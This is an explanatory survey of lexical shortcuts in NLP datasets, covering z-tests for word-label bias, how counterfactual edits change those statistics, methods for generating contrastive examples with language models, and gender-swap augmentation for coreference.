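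Gardner and colleagues start from the premise that no single word should predict the label in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a reviewer can also write that it is amazing anyone paid to see the film. The correlation reflects how reviewers tend to write, and a competent reader doesn't rely on it. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any one word, so with two labels each has a probability of 50%. This is stricter than the usual idea of a spurious correlation, which would count "horror" as spurious in a film review but not "dull". They accept that a system built only to sort reviews may as well use "amazing", but they are concerned with data meant to test or teach understanding.

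### How biased collection skews the counts

People who write or choose examples don't produce such balanced data. Gardner and colleagues model this by supposing that a person draws examples from a perfectly balanced supply. If an example contains a certain word but doesn't have the label the person associates with that word, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again.

Take 100 examples that contain "amazing", 50 positive and 50 negative. With r = 0.5, the person rejects 25 of the negative ones, which leaves 50 positive examples out of 75, or 0.67. In general, the probability of the favoured label given the word is

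p = 1 / (2 − r)

which runs from 0.5 with no rejection to 1 when the person rejects every mismatch. The "horror" reviews from the earlier example, 90 negative and 10 positive, correspond to r of about 0.89. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that anyone collects data this way, only that the outcome looks much the same.

Collecting more data by the same procedure doesn't help, because the share only gets closer to 1/(2 − r). Hiring more annotators averages out individual habits, but not the habits they all pick up from the same instructions.

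### The z-test

A word's share of a label will differ a little from 50% by chance, so the test has to take account of how often the word occurs. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a given label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected without bias. For a word seen 400 times with one of two labels 55% of the time, the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so z = 0.05/0.025 = 2. An unbiased word would reach this value by chance about 2% of the time.

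With the share fixed at 55%, z is 1 for a word seen 100 times, 5 for one seen 2,500 times and 10 for one seen 10,000 times. More words therefore count as biased in a larger dataset, even if the people who made it were no more biased. When Gardner and colleagues took a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words counted as biased than in the full dataset.

SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so testing each one at a 1% threshold would make about 280 look biased by chance alone. Gardner and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This raises the required z to about 5, so a word with z = 2 no longer counts as biased. With two labels, a word seen 400 times must now appear with one label 62.5% of the time to count, while a word seen 40,000 times needs only 51.25%.

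Some words in SNLI have z-scores far above the significance threshold. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted "nobody" in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other training pairs, which gives z of about 68. But many of the words that Gardner and colleagues found are ordinary ones that only slightly favor one label. "For" and "to" have the highest z for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. Earlier studies had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced dataset depends only on the share of a word's examples that have a given label. That ranking puts words that occur only once at the top unless the researcher sets an arbitrary minimum frequency, and it puts common words that slightly favor one label far down the list.

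To see whether models pick up these tilts, Gardner and colleagues gave a classifier one-word inputs, leaving either the premise or the hypothesis empty. When trained on SNLI, ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, gave each label a higher probability on the 50 words with the highest z for that label than on the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For a RoBERTa trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, it was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the result shows that the words sway the model but not how much they matter in a full sentence.

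The counts may also explain why the parser almost never changed where it attached a phrase beginning with "with". Many of the verb and preposition pairs from its contrast set were near or past the significance threshold in the training data, so the parser could have learned a fixed attachment for each pair.

### What edits do to the counts

Gardner and colleagues then asked when a set of edited examples, taken without the seeds, would be free of these biases. Two quantities matter for each word. The edit sensitivity s is the probability that the label changed, given that the word is in the edited text. The other, e, is the probability that the editor put the word there, so that the seed lacked it. If the seeds had the bias 1/(2 − r), the share of the favoured label in the edited examples is

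(1 − r(s − es + e/2)) / (2 − r)

This equals one half only if the seeds were unbiased to begin with (r = 0), every occurrence of the word is new (e = 1), or the label flips half the time (s = 1/2). An editor can't control whether the seeds were biased, and can't rewrite a text so thoroughly that no word from the seed remains. That leaves flipping the label half the time, by making equal numbers of label-flipping and label-preserving edits.

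The proof assumes that the words in a text, the choice of which words to edit and the flipping of the label are all independent. Real editing violates this assumption, since an editor might insert "great" because the label is becoming positive. Such an editor can introduce a bias into balanced data, or preserve an existing one even when exactly half the labels flip. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat the result as a guideline.

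They compared it with two of the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues published in 2020. The BoolQ set has 339 edited questions made from 70 seeds. Some edits keep the answer and others reverse it. For instance, changing "win" to "play in" in "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" changes the answer from no to yes. The median sensitivity across words was 0.43. Many words were significantly associated with one answer in the original questions, but almost none were in the edited ones.

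In the IMDb set, the editors reversed the verdict of every review, so the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word. The biases in the edited reviews were as large as in the originals, as the formula predicts. With s = 1 and e = 0, a word the editor left alone goes from 1/(2 − r) to (1 − r)/(2 − r), or from 67% to 33% when r = 0.5, so its bias stays the same size but reverses direction.

The BoolQ result is less clear than it looks. With only 339 questions, few words are common enough for the test to detect anything. A word that appears in 50 questions, 60% of which have the same answer, has a z of only 1.4. BoolQ also has more yes than no answers, so common words in the original questions lean towards yes even if none of them is a cue. Comparing each word's share of yes answers with the overall share, instead of 50%, would separate this imbalance from real cues.

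### Seeds and edits together

The advice to flip half the labels seems to contradict the earlier arithmetic, where rewriting every "horror" review to reverse its verdict balanced the word perfectly. The difference is that the proposition describes the edits alone, while counterfactually augmented data also includes the seeds. Take a word that has a 67% share in the seeds and that editors never touch:

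| Share of edits that flip the label | Edits alone | Seeds with one edit each | Seeds with four edits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 58% | 53% |
| 0.625 | 46% | 56% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 40% |

With one edit per seed, an unedited word is equally common with both labels only if every edit flips the label, because the bias in the edits then cancels the opposite bias in the seeds. With four edits per seed, flipping every label would bias the word towards the opposite label. In general, k edits per seed balance the word when the sensitivity, the fraction of edits that flip the label, is (k + 1)/(2k). On average, half of the examples in each group of a seed and its edits then have each label. The required sensitivity falls towards one half as k grows, because the seeds become a smaller part of the data.

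The IMDb edits that look worst under the proposition are therefore the right kind to combine with their seeds. They also suit a contrast set, because their bias is reversed and a model that relies on the original cue will get the edited review wrong.

Words that editors do change can still predict the label. If every rewriter removes "bad" from a negative review and inserts "great", then "bad" remains a negative word in the combined data and "great" becomes even more strongly positive. *CORE* ran the z-test on the human-edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues and found several words with a strong bias towards one label. The machine-made edits in *CORE* produced fewer such words, which the paper attributes to more varied edits. But 41% of a sample of its film review edits had the wrong label, and wrong labels also pull a word's share towards 50%.

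Gardner and colleagues also suggest why edits might help even when they leave the word counts skewed. In a task with many features, a random sample almost never contains two texts that differ in only one. The data then fit a simple rule whose answer rarely changes when one word does, and a learner that prefers simple rules will learn it. Seeds paired with label-flipping edits contradict that rule by showing that one change can flip the label. The argument is informal, because nobody has a precise measure of how strongly a sampled dataset constrains sensitivity to single changes.

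### Is every word correlation spurious?

Whether a high z for a word like "great" is a defect depends on whether the premise holds. Gardner and colleagues themselves note one exception. In the parsing data, "of" after "have" almost never attaches to the verb, which they attribute to English grammar rather than biased collection.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that the premise lumps together two kinds of correlation. He uses sentences such as "The pizza was delicious". If most reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change a sentence's sentiment, and reviewers with other tastes would reverse the correlation. "Delicious" also predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "greasy" does change the sentiment, so few readers would call the two correlations equally spurious.

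He then asks when "delicious" would carry no information about the label. Suppose 95% of positive sentences praise plainly ("was delicious") and 5% negate a criticism ("wasn't disappointing"), while 80% of negative sentences criticise plainly and 20% negate praise ("wasn't delicious"). If there are equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, 95 of every 115 sentences with a praising adjective are positive (83%), as are 5 of every 25 with a negation (20%). Both figures are 50% only if writers use negation in half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, so words with no link to the label should be extremely rare even in carefully collected data.

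A word that appears equally often with each label can still affect the label. If writers negated half of their sentences, "not" wouldn't predict sentiment by itself, but adding it to a sentence would still reverse the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is worth removing when the word predicts the label but changing the word doesn't change the label. Counting can show whether a word predicts the label, but determining whether changing it would change the label takes knowledge of the task.

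In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) similarly distinguish irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, from necessary ones, such as "not" in NLI, which affect the label but don't settle it. A tester can change the director's name and check that the prediction stays the same. Changing a necessary feature ought to change the prediction, so the tester has to keep the feature and vary its context, which introduces new difficulties. RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs in MNLI's development set where more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Some of the failure on HANS may therefore come from constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, rather than from reliance on overlap.

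Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that context can change what any word contributes, and point out that the same is true of phrases. For example, a training set might label the reviews "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set passes the test. But a model can memorise the four phrases and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

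The label in those four reviews depends on the combination of the two words. Balancing the pairs as well would give each combination both labels, which would remove what the model should learn along with the shortcut. By the same logic, balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave a dataset with no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate length would be useful.

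They also doubt that such a level is desirable, because readers need default assumptions when the context is incomplete, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift. However, they think models should not fall back on social stereotypes. Their alternatives include training on more negation and sarcasm, and letting a model decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The classifier labeled it "positive" with 99.99% confidence. The words "great" and "surprise" were among those that influenced the answer most, which also illustrates the reliance on individual words that worries Gardner and colleagues.

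To test the worry about phrases on real data, Serrano and colleagues weighted the SNLI training examples so that 3,866 words came as close as possible to being equally associated with the three labels. The average gap from balance fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for these words, but rose from 0.059 to 0.122 for a sample of 200 two-word sequences. RoBERTa-large models trained on the weighted data were still more accurate when a word came with its usual label than when it came with another, by more than chance could explain. The same was true of LSTMs trained from scratch, so pretraining cannot be the only cause.

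This result applies only partly to edited data. Weighting makes the 13 unusual "nobody" pairs count for more but adds no new ones, and Serrano and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety is one reason the bias survived. Edits do add new text, but they can still leave two-word cues in the data, because changing one word creates new two-word combinations with its neighbours.

The premise is easier to defend for a test set than for training data. A model that does well on a test with no word-label correlations can't have relied on single words, even if a word like "delicious" is legitimate evidence for a label. Eisenstein's objection is strong for training data, and Gardner and colleagues say only that models "presumably" need balanced data.

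### Auditing an edited dataset

Even someone who rejects the premise can use the z-test to find out what editors did. The test should cover the seeds and edits together, because that is what the model will train on, and it should compare each word with the overall share of the label. The list of high-z words then needs sorting by hand:

- **Words the editors had no reason to touch**, such as "horror". A high z here means that the edits covered too few of the seeds or that rewriters dropped the word.
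- **Words that express the answer**, such as "great". A high z is expected, but a handful of words far above the rest suggests that editors kept making the same substitution, which is the lack of variety that Joshi and He warn about.
- **Words that are more biased after editing than before**, such as "no" in a contradiction. These are the most useful finds, because the editing itself probably produced the new cue.

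A researcher who runs the test after each batch of edits can change the instructions while editing continues, as Gardner and colleagues recommend. Edit sensitivity is just as easy to monitor. If the combined data has two labels and two edits per seed, about three quarters of the edits should flip the label.

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) applied the same count to features other than single words, including two-word sequences, length, word overlap and the guesses of a hypothesis-only classifier. They then discarded examples that carried the most biased features. This filter removed about 85% of the first pairs they tried it on, which GPT-2 had written after training on SNLI, so they retrained the generator to avoid those features. BERT trained on filtered original and generated data scored 82.8%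 on the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, up from 80.3%, but its score on the full test set fell from 90.5% to 88.1%. The new training set was also about 70% larger, which may account for some of the gain.

Filtering lowers the scores but does not remove all the cues. *FinNLI* (2025) used the method on financial sentence pairs written by a Llama model. The highest z was 94.7 before filtering, for "may" with the neutral label. Afterwards it was 35.2, for word overlap above one half with entailment, which is still far above any threshold for chance.

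A high z also doesn't show that a model will use the cue, as Ravuru and Srivastava found for one strongly correlated feature. In a small dataset, the test can miss even a strong bias, so a low z doesn't rule one out. An auditor can use the list to choose which cues to test on a trained model with Ravuru and Srivastava's method.

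## Contrastive examples written by language models

A program that writes contrastive examples has to make a small edit that reads naturally and label the result correctly. Language models now make such edits well, but labelling is still less reliable. A wrong label trains a model towards the mistake that the example was meant to prevent.

### From word lists to large models

The simplest editors swap positive and negative words for their opposites. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this fails. A reviewer began "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" and ended by looking forward to buying the game for another console. An antonym program changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which left the review as positive as before. Word lists also don't help when a text expresses an opinion without using any of the listed words.

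Polyjuice (2021) is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on existing datasets of edited pairs (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). The user picks one of eight edit types, including negation, quantifier changes, insertion and deletion (*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, 2023). The user can also mark where the edit should go with a placeholder, though some outputs in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) still contained it. Polyjuice needs existing pairs to learn from, which many tasks lack (*TIGTEC*, 2023). It also doesn't aim for a particular label, so people have to label its outputs.

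In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) removed the need for both the pairs and the labellers. They train a RoBERTa classifier on the original data, use its gradients to find the words that most affect its answer, and blank those words out. T5, a model pretrained to fill gaps in text, then writes replacements to fit a new label. With ordinary training T5 often restores the original words whatever label it receives, so the loss has a second term. For a removed word z, surrounding text c, true label y and a different label ŷ, it is

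L = −log P(z | c, y) − α·log(1 − P(z | c, ŷ))

The first term rewards restoring the word under its original label, and the second penalises restoring it under a different label. If T5 gives the original word a probability of 0.9 under the wrong label, the second term adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 0.1. With the second term, 69% of edits changed the label, up from 42% without it. One seed pairs "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" with the hypothesis "The men riding together", and AutoCAD changed the hypothesis to "The men riding horses", a contradiction.

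Wen and colleagues then keep only the edits that the RoBERTa classifier labels as requested. They acknowledge that this classifier was trained on data containing the shortcuts, so they edit only the examples it classifies correctly.

Howard and colleagues thought that minimal edits were themselves the problem, because they are simple and often sound unnatural. They used two versions of GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned, one on positive sentences and one on negative ones. To make a counterpart to a positive review, the negative model writes a new sentence that has to include the original's topic words. The rental review became one whose writer can't recommend the game. Larger edits bring more variety but are more likely to leave the sentiment unchanged. Only about half of 50 sampled edits from the version that stays closer to the original had changed it. Sentences that the models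 wrote without the topic words were much less useful as training data, so the best edits lay somewhere between a minimal change and a new review.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, used a much larger generator, GPT-3, and did not have to train it at all. They worked on NLI:

1. A parser splits the premise of an SNLI example into phrases.
2. GPT-3 fills in each phrase in turn, with the instruction that the hypothesis should now be true, false or possible. Nobody knows in advance which phrase will change the label, so the method generates far more edits than it needs.
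3. Simple rules remove outputs that repeat the prompt, use common negation words to reach the new label, or make the premise and hypothesis overlap too much.
4. A DeBERTa model with strong NLI results acts as the teacher. It keeps an edit if the probability of the new label rises by a large margin between the old premise and the new one.

Crowdworkers labelled a sample of 510 edits. Their label matched the intended one for 83.1% of the machine-written edits and 82.6% of the edits written by Kaushik and colleagues' workers. GPT-3 was worse than people at writing contradictions, often producing a neutral pair instead.

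DISCO also worked well as training data. Over seven challenge sets, RoBERTa-large averaged 74.8% after training on 100,000 SNLI examples and 79.9% with the DISCO data added. Training on all 549,367 SNLI examples gave only 75.9%. Some of the gain from DISCO may come from the choice of which examples to edit, since Chen and colleagues edited only the SNLI examples that models find ambiguous.

### Editing the opinion about one thing

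A sentence can praise one feature of a product and criticise another. Aspect-based sentiment analysis is the task of finding the opinion about a named feature, called the aspect. A contrastive example for this task has to reverse one opinion and leave the others alone, which is a demanding test of an automatic editor. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, published an editor for it in July 2026. It works like this on the sentence "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull", with the battery as the aspect:

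1. It chooses the span to edit. Each word gets a score for its closeness to "battery", its grammatical connection to it and, optionally, its influence on a classifier's answer. The unbroken stretch with the highest total is the span, here "lasts all day". (The formula works only if some words score below zero, because otherwise the whole sentence would always have the highest total.)
2. A text generator receives the span, its surroundings and the target sentiment, and writes a new span, "drains quickly". The program copies the rest of the sentence unchanged.
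3. A repair step fixes the grammar, under instructions to leave the other aspects, names and numbers alone.
4. A parser turns both sentences into graphs of their meaning. Leaving out the edited part, the program divides the number of links the two graphs share by the number that appear in either. A score of 1 means that nothing else changed.
5. The candidate has to pass six checks. A classifier must now label the battery negative and must still label the screen negative. The new sentence must be close in meaning to the old one, fluent, and free of mixed opinions about the battery. The edit must also be small. Here it changes or removes three of ten words, which gives a score of 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.
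6. The program ranks the surviving candidates by a weighted sum of these scores and keeps the best.

Two rejected edits show the kinds of errors the checks are meant to catch. Changing "The trackpad is nice and smooth" to "The trackpad is poor and smooth" adds a criticism but keeps the compliment "smooth." Changing "easy to use" to "a bad laptop" makes the sentence more negative but gives no opinion about how easy the laptop is to use.

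About 69% of candidates passed the checks. Rafiuddin and colleagues also removed the checks one at a time, which shows how easily a single measure can make an editor look better than it is. Without the check on other aspects, the share of edits that reversed the target opinion rose from 92.4% to 94.1%, but the share that left the other opinions alone fell from 91.1% to 69.6%. Without the check for mixed opinions, 74.5% of candidates passed, but the share containing a contradiction rose from 4.6% to 13.8%.

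They then added edits from several editors to the training data. These are the scores, in percent, on ordinary test examples and on pairs of an original and its edited copy:

| Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| With word-list edits | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| With direct edits to the meaning graph | 86.9 | 65.3 |
| With rewrites from a prompt, without the full checks | 87.6 | 68.7 |
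| With checked edits | 88.4 | 74.6 |

The word-list edits slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary examples, and 46.7% of these edits contained a contradiction. The checked edits helped most, with gains of 11.8 points on the pairs and 1.2 points on ordinary examples.

The larger gain should be discounted somewhat because the test pairs appear to come from the same editor as the best training edits. A model could therefore score higher by learning the editor's habits, as it could with Kaushik and colleagues' workers. The comparison also has no baseline that uses an equal number of new examples. No person checked the labels, and Rafiuddin and colleagues leave human validation to future work.

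### Good edits help and bad ones do harm

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, present iFlip, a system in which a language model edits a text and a fine-tuned BERT classifies the result. If BERT doesn't give the target label, the language model receives feedback and revises the edit, up to five times. The feedback can be BERT's confidence, a list of the words that influenced BERT most, or a critique written by the language model.

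Stopping the loop at the first success matters. When a 7-billion-parameter generator using confidence feedback kept revising film reviews after they had passed, the share that ended with a changed prediction fell from 96.4% to 67.7%, because later revisions undid earlier successes.

Wang and colleagues compared iFlip's edits as training data with edits from three other methods that use language models. A classifier trained only on the original film reviews scored 77.9%. Adding iFlip's edits raised the score to between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the feedback, while edits from CGG, one of the other methods, lowered it to 61.4%. On news topics, the classifier scored 66.9% with the original data, 77.9% to 81.8% with iFlip, and 46.3% with CGG. The augmented sets are larger than the original data, so some of iFlip's gain may come from the extra text, but extra text can't explain why scores fell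 with CGG by about 17 points on reviews and 21 on news.

The CGG result also suggests that the usual measure of quality, how often edits change a classifier's prediction, can mislead. CGG's film-review edits changed BERT's prediction 88.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as those of another method, Causal What-Ifs, at 89.0%. Yet the edits from Causal What-Ifs raised accuracy to 91.9%. CGG steers its edits towards the words that matter most to the classifier, so it may often have changed BERT's prediction without reversing the review's verdict, which determines the correct label.

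*Macro* (May 2026) trains the model that writes the contrastive examples. The model writes several edits of each seed and scores them on whether they change its own prediction, how decisively they do so, and how little they alter the seed. It then learns to prefer its best edit to its worst through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. An exact copy of the seed counts as the worst edit.

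The benefit for classification was small. On two topic datasets in seven languages, adding the trained generator's edits raised Gemma3-12B's accuracy by 0.6 and 0.4 points over fine-tuning on the original data alone. Adding edits from the generator before this training lowered accuracy. On the second dataset, accuracy fell in four of the seven languages even with the trained generator's edits, so the average gain there could easily be noise.

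### What goes wrong

The most common failure is an edit that does not change the label. NLI is the hardest case because reversing an important word often leaves the logical relation between the sentences unchanged. When iFlip edited premises, fewer than 30% of its first attempts succeeded. Other edits change the label to the wrong one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the generator was supposed to turn a neutral pair into a contradiction but produced an entailment.

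A generator can also succeed by rewriting the whole text. Wang and colleagues found that language models often ignored the list of important words and rephrased whole sentences. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, their edited film reviews had a similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, but their edited news articles scored only about 0.5. The lower similarity may be unavoidable when a report on foreign affairs has to become one about sport. In *Macro*, removing the penalty for large edits raised the success rate in every language but produced texts far from their seeds. Such texts change irrelevant features too, so they are closer to new examples than contrastive ones.

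Repetition is harder to notice, because each edit can be fine by itself. Language models often return the same text when asked for several versions, and sometimes return the seed unchanged. The *Macro* pipeline deletes the duplicates. Repetition across seeds matters more, because a model trained on one type of edit can do worse on others, as Joshi and He found. DISCO reduces it by editing every phrase of the premise in turn. Its edits scored 0.23 on a measure of how much the edits in a set repeat one another's wording, where 0 means no repetition, while human edits scored 0.79.

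The filter can also fail. *Truth or Twist?* compared 15 judge models with 90 people who labelled edits by five generators. Even the best judges were off by 22.78 percentage points on average when estimating the share of edits that had changed the label. For one of the two editing methods, people found that 42% to 67% of the film-review edits had changed the sentiment, and every judge's estimate was at least 15 points higher. On SNLI, by contrast, people found that all the sampled edits had changed the label, while the judges recognised between 38% and 86%. Such a filter would let wrong labels into the sentiment data and throw away good NLI examples. The human labels were imperfect too, since people agreed with one another only moderately, and there were 45 edits for each combination of generator and dataset.

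Judges agreed best with people when they were unrelated to the generator and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Judges fine-tuned on the dataset agreed worst, although they generally had the highest accuracy on the original task. This is a problem for the common design, used in both AutoCAD and iFlip, in which such a classifier decides which edits succeeded. *Truth or Twist?* suggests data contamination as a cause. Shortcuts are another possible cause, because a classifier fine-tuned on SNLI has learned the cues that the edits should break.

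Suppose a generator writes 100 correct contradictions and 100 correct entailments that all contain "not", so the word doesn't predict the label. If the judge that filters them treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, it might accept 95 of the contradictions and 60 of the entailments. In the filtered set, "not" would then predict contradiction 61% of the time, so a model could learn the shortcut even though every label is correct.

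Filtering rules can also remove useful examples. When building DISCO, Chen and colleagues removed edits with heavy word overlap because overlap is a known cue for entailment. But non-entailed pairs with heavy overlap teach a model not to rely on that cue, so removing them may be why DISCO helped less on HANS than on most of the other tests. RoBERTa-large scored 70.7% on HANS after training on the DISCO data alone, and 89.4% after training on WANLI, a dataset of new examples that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled. Averaged over the seven challenge sets, though, the model scored higher with DISCO than with WANLI, 79.9% to 72.4%.

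### Machine edits against human ones

Several of these studies also trained models on the human edits collected by Kaushik and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Study and trained model | Test | No edits | Machine edits | Human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, BERT-base | Six NLI sets | 60.4 | 68.4 | 65.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, RoBERTa-large | Six NLI sets | 75.1 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
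| Chen and colleagues, RoBERTa-large | Seven NLI challenge sets | 74.8 | 79.9 | 77.8 |
| Howard and colleagues, RoBERTa-base | Amazon reviews | 90.4 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Howard and colleagues, RoBERTa-base | Twitter | 77.9 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Film reviews | 77.9 | 87.9–93.1 | 92.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | SNLI, hypotheses edited | 40.9 | 37.5–44.1 | 58.4 |

Machine edits match human ones on most rows, partly because more of them were used. Chen and colleagues added about 65,000 machine-made examples but only 8,330 from the human set, so each human example probably helped more. Howard and colleagues used equal numbers of each, and the machine edits did as well as the human ones on Amazon reviews and worse on Twitter.

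The last row shows the clearest failure. iFlip's edits to SNLI hypotheses left the classifier within a few points of where it started, while human edits added 17.5 points. The classifier trained without edits was not far above chance (a third), so it had much room to improve. Between 74% and 83% of the machine edits passed the BERT filter, which again suggests that passing the filter is a weak indicator of an edit's value. All these comparisons concern sentiment and NLI.

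### If a model can write the contrast, why train on it?

Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could write edits that change an example's label. Their doubt has become an objection to training on edits written by models. The argument is that a model that can turn an entailment into a contradiction, and confirm that it has done so, can already do natural language inference (NLI), so its owner could use it directly and skip the training data.

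One reason to have a large model write the examples is to train a smaller one. Chen and colleagues used examples written by GPT-3 to train RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters and runs cheaply on ordinary hardware. For someone who has to classify millions of texts, paying for GPT-3 to write 75,000 examples can be much cheaper than paying for it to classify every text.

Writing an example to fit a label is easier than labelling an arbitrary one, because the language model is given the answer and can choose whichever edit is easiest. It can also fail often, as long as the failures are filtered out. GPT-3 did not have to solve every SNLI problem to produce DISCO, because a teacher model discarded most of its mistakes. However, the surviving edits are probably the ones that were easy for both models, so the hardest contrasts are missing.

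The objection is much stronger when one model does every step. In *Macro*, Gemma3-12B wrote the edits, decided which ones had the new label and then trained on them. At most, it could learn to apply its existing knowledge more consistently, and the gains of around half a point fit this explanation. A separate judge helps only if it knows something the generator doesn't, or at least makes different mistakes.

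A good reply to the objection would justify using a large model to make training data for a small one, but it wouldn't show that the data should be contrastive, since the large model could label ordinary examples instead. The closest test of this is Hamman and colleagues' equal-size comparison, in which the edits beat ordinary examples.

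## Gender swaps and hate-speech detection

When the shortcut is a word for a kind of person, a model that relies on it treats people unequally. It can also be hard to say how much the word should count. A program that works out whom a pronoun refers to should ignore the fact that most nurses are women. A program that detects hate speech has to consider which group a post is about, but it shouldn't treat every mention of the group as an attack. Researchers have mostly used label-preserving edits for pronoun resolution and label-flipping edits for hate-speech detection.

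### Swapping gender in coreference

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a challenge set that tests whether programs for this task rely on gender stereotypes. It has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, split evenly between development and testing. Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The mechanic called the receptionist because he needed an address". "He" refers to the mechanic, which fits the stereotype, and the same sentence with "she" goes against it. The stereotypical gender for each job is based on US labour statistics.

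Working out who the pronoun refers to in a Type 1 sentence, like this one, requires knowledge of the world, while in Type 2 sentences, such as "The mechanic called the receptionist and then thanked her for the address", the grammar is enough.

The usual training corpus, OntoNotes, encourages the shortcut. Over 80% of the people it refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Zhao and colleagues therefore made a copy of the corpus with the genders swapped and trained on both versions. They first replaced names with placeholders and then swapped the gendered words, so "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". They collected the word swaps from crowdworkers and turned the common ones into rules.

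Swapping genders preserves the label because the same words still refer to the same person. If "doctor" goes with "he" 80 times and "she" 20 times, the swapped copy adds 80 cases of "she" and 20 of "he", so the pronoun no longer predicts the occupation.

Zhao and colleagues tested three systems: a neural network, an older system with hand-designed features, and a set of fixed rules that can't be retrained. For the first two, they also removed gender bias from outside resources, such as the pretrained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent each word's meaning). These are the F1 scores, which combine how many of a system's links are correct with how many of the correct links it finds:

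| System | Type 1, fits stereotype | Type 1, against it | Type 2, fits stereotype | Type 2, against it | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, original | 74.9 | 47.7 | 88.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 |
| Neural, all changes | 62.4 | 60.3 | 78.4 | 78.0 | 66.5 |
| Feature-based, original | 62.9 | 58.3 | 68.5 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Feature-based, all changes | 62.2 | 60.6 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| Rules | 72.0 | 37.5 | 47.8 | 26.6 | 58.7 |

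The neural system's gap on Type 1 sentences fell from 27.2 points to 2.1, while its OntoNotes score fell by less than a point. Its average on Type 1 sentences stayed at 61.3, because it gained 12.6 points where the stereotype is wrong and lost 12.5 where it is right. It had mostly stopped relying on the stereotype but was no better at working out whom the pronoun referred to.

Gender swapping produced most of the reduction in the neural system's Type 1 gap on the development sentences. The gap was 26.6 points at first, 21.3 with anonymised names, 5.9 after adding the swapped copies, and 1.1 after also treating the word vectors.

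Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, independently proposed the same remedy and named it counterfactual data augmentation. The name is easily confused with counterfactually augmented data, whose edits flip the label. The researchers measured bias as the difference between a model's scores for linking an occupation to "he" and to "she", in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late". Swapping reduced the average difference by 66% in one neural system, whose F1 score on the ordinary test rose slightly, from 67.2 to 67.4. In models trained on the original text, bias grew as the loss fell, as we would expect if the stereotype helps to predict the training data.

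### Names and grammatical gender

Swapping gendered words one at a time can produce nonsense, such as turning "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore left a gendered word unchanged when it referred to a named person. This left a lot of text unswapped, which is probably why their method reduced bias in a language model by 46%, compared with 85% for a version that swapped every gendered word.

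In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) warned that the exception could strengthen a stereotype. If a text says that Tom is a powerful executive and calls him "he", the copy repeats "he" next to "executive". Whether the association grows depends on how names are distributed. Suppose "executive" appears with "he" 60 times and "she" 40 times. If half of each group are named, the original and copy together have 110 cases of "he" and 90 of "she", so the share of "he" falls from 60% to 55%. If all the men are named and none of the women are, it rises to 80%.

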